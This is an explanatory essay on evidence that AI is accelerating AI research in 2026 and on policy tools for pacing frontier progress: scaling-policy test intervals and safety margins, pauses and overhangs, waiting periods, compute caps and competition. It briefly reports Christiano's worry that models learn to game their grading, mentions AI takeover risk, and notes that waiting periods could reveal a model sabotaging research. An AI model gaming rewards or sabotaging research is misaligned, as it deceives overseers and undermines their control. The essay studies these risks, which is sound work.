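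Several forecasts changed in November 2026 because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much AI must be helping if it caused the doubling.

Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply between half and two-thirds of it, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. In Cotra's simple model, making researchers four times as productive only doubles the rate at which they improve algorithms, because experiments also take computing power. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers' productivity must have risen four- to ninefold for total progress to have doubled. Because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, the figure may now be about ten. Anthropic's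 staff informally put it at about twelve, up from about four in the spring.

Cotra compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and dozens of small steps could then happen within one response time.

METR's findings made Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) much more confident that AI will soon automate all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Better AI clearly supplies more research labour, and that labour has already sped up progress without a matching acceleration in computing power. This rules out the strictest theories of a computing bottleneck, but a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. Even without further acceleration, Davidson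 expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is already more than society can handle.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts more sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

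Most of their methods put the first milestone between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the methods rely on METR's uncertain estimate or Anthropic's own data.

Ege Erdil, another researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040. Even on this forecast, there is a one-in-five chance that governments will have only about two years to prepare.

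Christiano defended gradual progress for years, but Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto that year that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. They could learn this gradually, with each model slightly better than the last at getting a high score it hasn't earned.

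## Can developers and governments choose the size of the steps?

In 2023 and 2024, three AI companies tied their safety tests to the size of a step. Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests after any increase of more than twofold, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase, according to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024). The invented developer gains 2.5 points per doubling of inputs, so under these rules it would test about every 5, 2.5 and 6.5 points, respectively.

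The rules limited how much a model could improve between tests, but not how much better it could be than the previous model. A company could still train a model a thousand times larger, as long as it stopped to test along the way and the results allowed it to continue.

### Test intervals and safety margins

Anthropic designed its tests to raise an alarm before a model becomes dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so that the alarm would go off at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

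Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 1,200 units of effective compute, so the alarm level is 200. In the worst case, the company tests the model at 199 units, finds nothing and keeps training until the next test is due.

| Tests after every | Effective compute at the next test | Further growth possible before danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold increase | 398 | 3-fold |
| 4-fold increase | 796 | 1.5-fold |
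| 6-fold increase | 1,194 | Almost none |
| 8-fold increase | 1,592 | Already past it |

In general,

room left in the worst case = safety margin ÷ test interval

Anthropic chose a margin larger than its interval so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests, which can take a long time. Google DeepMind used a multiple of six for both the margin and the interval, which leaves no room in the worst case unless training stops during the tests. With the same margin, OpenAI's shorter interval would have left the most room, but the company didn't state its margin as a multiple.

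The arithmetic works only if effective compute tracks the dangerous ability. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from general measures, such as how well a model predicts text, but a new training method could improve a model's hacking far more than its text prediction. For the invented developer, a sixfold margin is worth about 6.5 points, so a jump of 20 points could carry a model past both the alarm and the danger level before anyone tested it. If that happened, Anthropic planned to lock down access to the model at once and have its leaders decide whether to delete it. OpenAI's clause about breakthroughs covers the same problem, but it applies only once someone recognises the breakthrough.

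### The rules in 2026

By 2026, the companies were relying less on fixed multiples and more on judgment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) had already added tests for any top model that might show an exceptional increase over earlier ones. Under the 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally. It may test more often, or lower its alert threshold, if progress becomes too fast for its safety margin. Using judgment is more sensible than a fixed multiple when progress is speeding up, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

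In its policy of July 2026, Anthropic replaced its fixed safety levels with written arguments that its models are safe enough. Anthropic will consider one of the policy's thresholds crossed if capability advances at twice its fastest earlier pace, measured over at least three generations of models built without much help from AI, and if automated research is a plausible cause. If effective compute used to grow ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at twice that pace. METR's October estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled is close to this threshold, though METR measured only well-specified tasks.

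OpenAI applies stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. *Path to Astra* describes the first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A threshold like this can hold back a model that has reached it, but it doesn't stop a company from building a model far past the threshold in one step.

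### Would a pause lead to a larger jump?

The simplest way to control AI progress is to pause it. The usual objection is that a pause creates an overhang. If chips and ideas accumulate while nobody trains new models, the first model afterwards could be a much larger step than any the pause prevented.

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make a fast takeoff more likely. Companies normally use new chips and methods soon after they get them, which keeps progress fairly smooth. Belrose expected a pause to break that pattern and to deprive alignment researchers of feedback from new models.

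Paul Christiano's version was more about unused ability than unused chips. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defended his work on training models with human feedback, which had made them more useful. Without it, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and change would have come more abruptly once they realised their mistake. But later that year, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that a long, well-enforced global pause could reduce risk significantly if the world were united behind it. The pause he described included a moratorium on making some kinds of computing hardware, which would limit the overhang.

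How large the jump is depends on how much accumulates. Suppose the invented developer, whose inputs double every three months, trains nothing for a year:

- If its inputs keep doubling on schedule, its next model can be 10 points better instead of 2.5. It lands exactly on the old trend, so the pause has delayed nothing in the end and has replaced four small steps with a jump.
- If its inputs grow half as fast, the next model can be 5 points better, and the developer is six months behind the old trend.
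- If its inputs don't grow at all, it resumes with ordinary steps a full year late.

Which case is realistic depends on what the pause forbids. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a proposal that companies spend all their computing power on serving customers until better rules are ready. Companies would still have a reason to buy chips. They might also stockpile training data, and their researchers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models. A pause that stopped AI systems from doing research would let fewer ideas accumulate than one that stopped only large training runs.

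Even a large overhang does not make a jump inevitable. When the pause ends, a government could require companies to use the extra chips in stages, with tests in between. The overhang objection to pauses is strongest when a pause ends suddenly and competitors all rush to use the chips they have saved.

A pause can also be worthwhile despite the jump if people use the time well. In the earlier illustrative example, a 10-point jump carries a 1.7% risk, compared with 0.8% for four ordinary steps. To make up the difference, the pause would have to cut the part of the risk that depends on step size by more than half, beyond any reduction researchers would have achieved without it. That would be hard in a single year, but it may be possible if safety research is as productive as some of its supporters believe.

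### Waiting periods and delays

In late November 2026, Amodei proposed a way to slow AI development without a pause. A company that finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Amodei wants to keep models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding.

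Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

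A commenter on that post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a strange thing to do just for show.

The AI Futures Project put all three measures into its model of AI progress:

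| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The project estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and it did not estimate the delay's other effects. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

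The six weeks shrink to three days because Anthropic delayed only one part of its work. Its researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models, so they should have better methods when pretraining starts. This is a small overhang, and it may make the next model a slightly larger step than it would have been in November. The delay is probably still worthwhile if it prevents someone from stealing the model.

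A waiting period instead slows the feedback from one model to the next. If a company produces a model every three months, a 90-day wait means that the newest model it may use as a research assistant is about one behind its latest. With a new model every month, the gap is about three models. The rule therefore has its largest effect when progress is fastest, which is when people most need the time. Anyone who doubts that AI will speed up research has little reason to object.

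The wait also gives people a chance to find out whether a model is sabotaging research before it helps to build its successor. A longer wait could have the added benefit of reversing the usual gap between internal and public access. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for their AI research. The public would then probably get many models before the company's own AI researchers did.

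But a waiting period doesn't cap the size of a step. A company could spend the 90 days training a model twenty points better than its last one, as long as people and older models did the research. The rule would probably make steps a little smaller, because the researchers would have weaker tools. Auditors enforcing the rule would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. They might need exceptions for testing and safety work, which companies could try to exploit.

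### Caps on computing power

Governments could instead limit how much computing power companies use to improve AI. The AI Futures Project's example would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. The publication requirement is meant to stop companies from disguising capabilities research as safety research, because they would have to share the results with their competitors.

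A cap on research computing would mainly increase the time between steps. A company limited to a twentieth of its usual research computing would progress more slowly, but it could still choose between making many small improvements and saving its allowance for one large training run.

The cap also creates an overhang. If a government lifted a 5% cap overnight, companies could use twenty times as much computing power for research. For the invented developer, that is more than four doublings, or about 11 points, if computing power is the only input that matters. If the government instead let the share double every three months, the developer could return to almost full use in four ordinary steps. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of unused computing power "dry tinder" and worries about it most in long international agreements. It proposes mutually assured compute destruction, which is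 supposed to keep either side from leaving the deal with its spare chips intact.

Another drawback of a fixed cap is that it adds most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and the models are more useful for safety research.

A government could also limit risk directly. For example, outside assessors might require each company to keep its risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. That is an enormous risk to permit; US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. This proposal deals with jumps more directly than the others, because a company would need a plan for a training run that produced a more capable model than expected. But it would depend on assessors making good judgments under heavy commercial pressure. The AI Futures Project first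 called a well-run version of this approach ideal, but it now argues that caps on research computing are better for the moment. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

| Measure | Size of steps | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests at fixed intervals | No limit, but fewer surprises | Delays a model only if tests find a problem |
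| Waiting period | Probably slightly smaller | Spaces steps out, especially when progress is fast |
| One-off pretraining delay | The same or slightly larger | Moves one step later |
| Cap on research computing | The company decides, with a possible jump if the cap ends suddenly | Spaces steps out |
| Pause | None during the pause, possibly a jump afterwards | Moves later steps back, unless an overhang cancels the delay |

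### Splitting a gain into parts

Amodei's waiting period would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose a government defines this as a gain of at least five points. A company that gains ten points at once would have to wait, but one that gains them in four weekly steps of 2.5 points might never have to if the government compares each model only with the last. This is the problem of shifting baselines again, but here the company has a reason to cause it deliberately.

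Opponents of jumps want companies to take smaller steps because the wait between steps is supposed to make the gain safer. But a company encouraged to take smaller steps could replace one jump with four steps in a month, which would leave people little time to learn from each model.

The estimate of a two-month delay assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. If companies can avoid the wait by splitting their gains into smaller steps, the real delay could be much shorter.

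A government could fix the rule in at least two ways. It could compare each model with the last one that completed its waiting period. In the example, the second small step would then reach the five-point limit. Google DeepMind already does something similar with its tests, comparing later versions of a model with the last version that had a full assessment. Alternatively, the government could base the rule only on a model's age, as in the nine-month proposal, so that splitting a gain into smaller steps would achieve nothing. Regulators would still have to prevent companies from making models look weaker than they are. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators could usually detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and checking whether its score rises suspiciously.

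Some safety rules encourage larger steps instead. Amodei also wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. If every assessment costs the same, a company can save money by training fewer models and making each step larger. Regulators could avoid this by asking for short assessments of small changes and thorough assessments of large ones, with each change measured from the last thorough assessment. An age rule is less of a problem, because the waiting periods for several models can overlap.

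### Competition

A company can choose the size of its own steps much more easily than the size of everyone's. If the leading company slows down alone, it can delay the frontier by at most its lead. With a lead of one month, a six-week delay holds back the frontier for at most a month, after which a rival has the best model. The delay might still make the company's own model safer.

Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single company that waited 90 days could therefore lose its whole lead, while a law making all US companies wait would use up only part of the country's lead over China. This is a good argument for legislation over voluntary promises. Companies could also agree on limits among themselves, but Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government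 support.

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A commenter on the pretraining delay explained why a company might reason this way. Its staff might think that things have about an 80% chance of going well if they build advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. If stopping just gives that competitor the lead, it makes a good outcome less likely. But several companies can believe this about one another, and they can't all be right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that its racing encourages others to race.

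Slowing down might shrink the US lead less than it seems. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. Much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods that American researchers discovered. US companies also can't yet reliably protect their models from theft by a foreign government, so if they race ahead with poor security, China could get the same capabilities almost immediately. Better security could leave the US with a larger lead when it matters most, even after a slower start. If China did begin to catch up, US companies could speed up again.

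These estimates are uncertain. If they are wrong, the US might notice too late that it had lost its lead, or find that speeding up again meant taking the large, hurried step that the slowdown was supposed to prevent. Still, even a six-month lead seems long enough to allow a wait of two or three months. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, agrees with Amodei that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

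They disagree more about whether such precautions are enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and in September he argued that even an extra year or two could help greatly. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risks very small, far longer than the US lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. The AI Futures Project estimates that slowing down within the US could gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.
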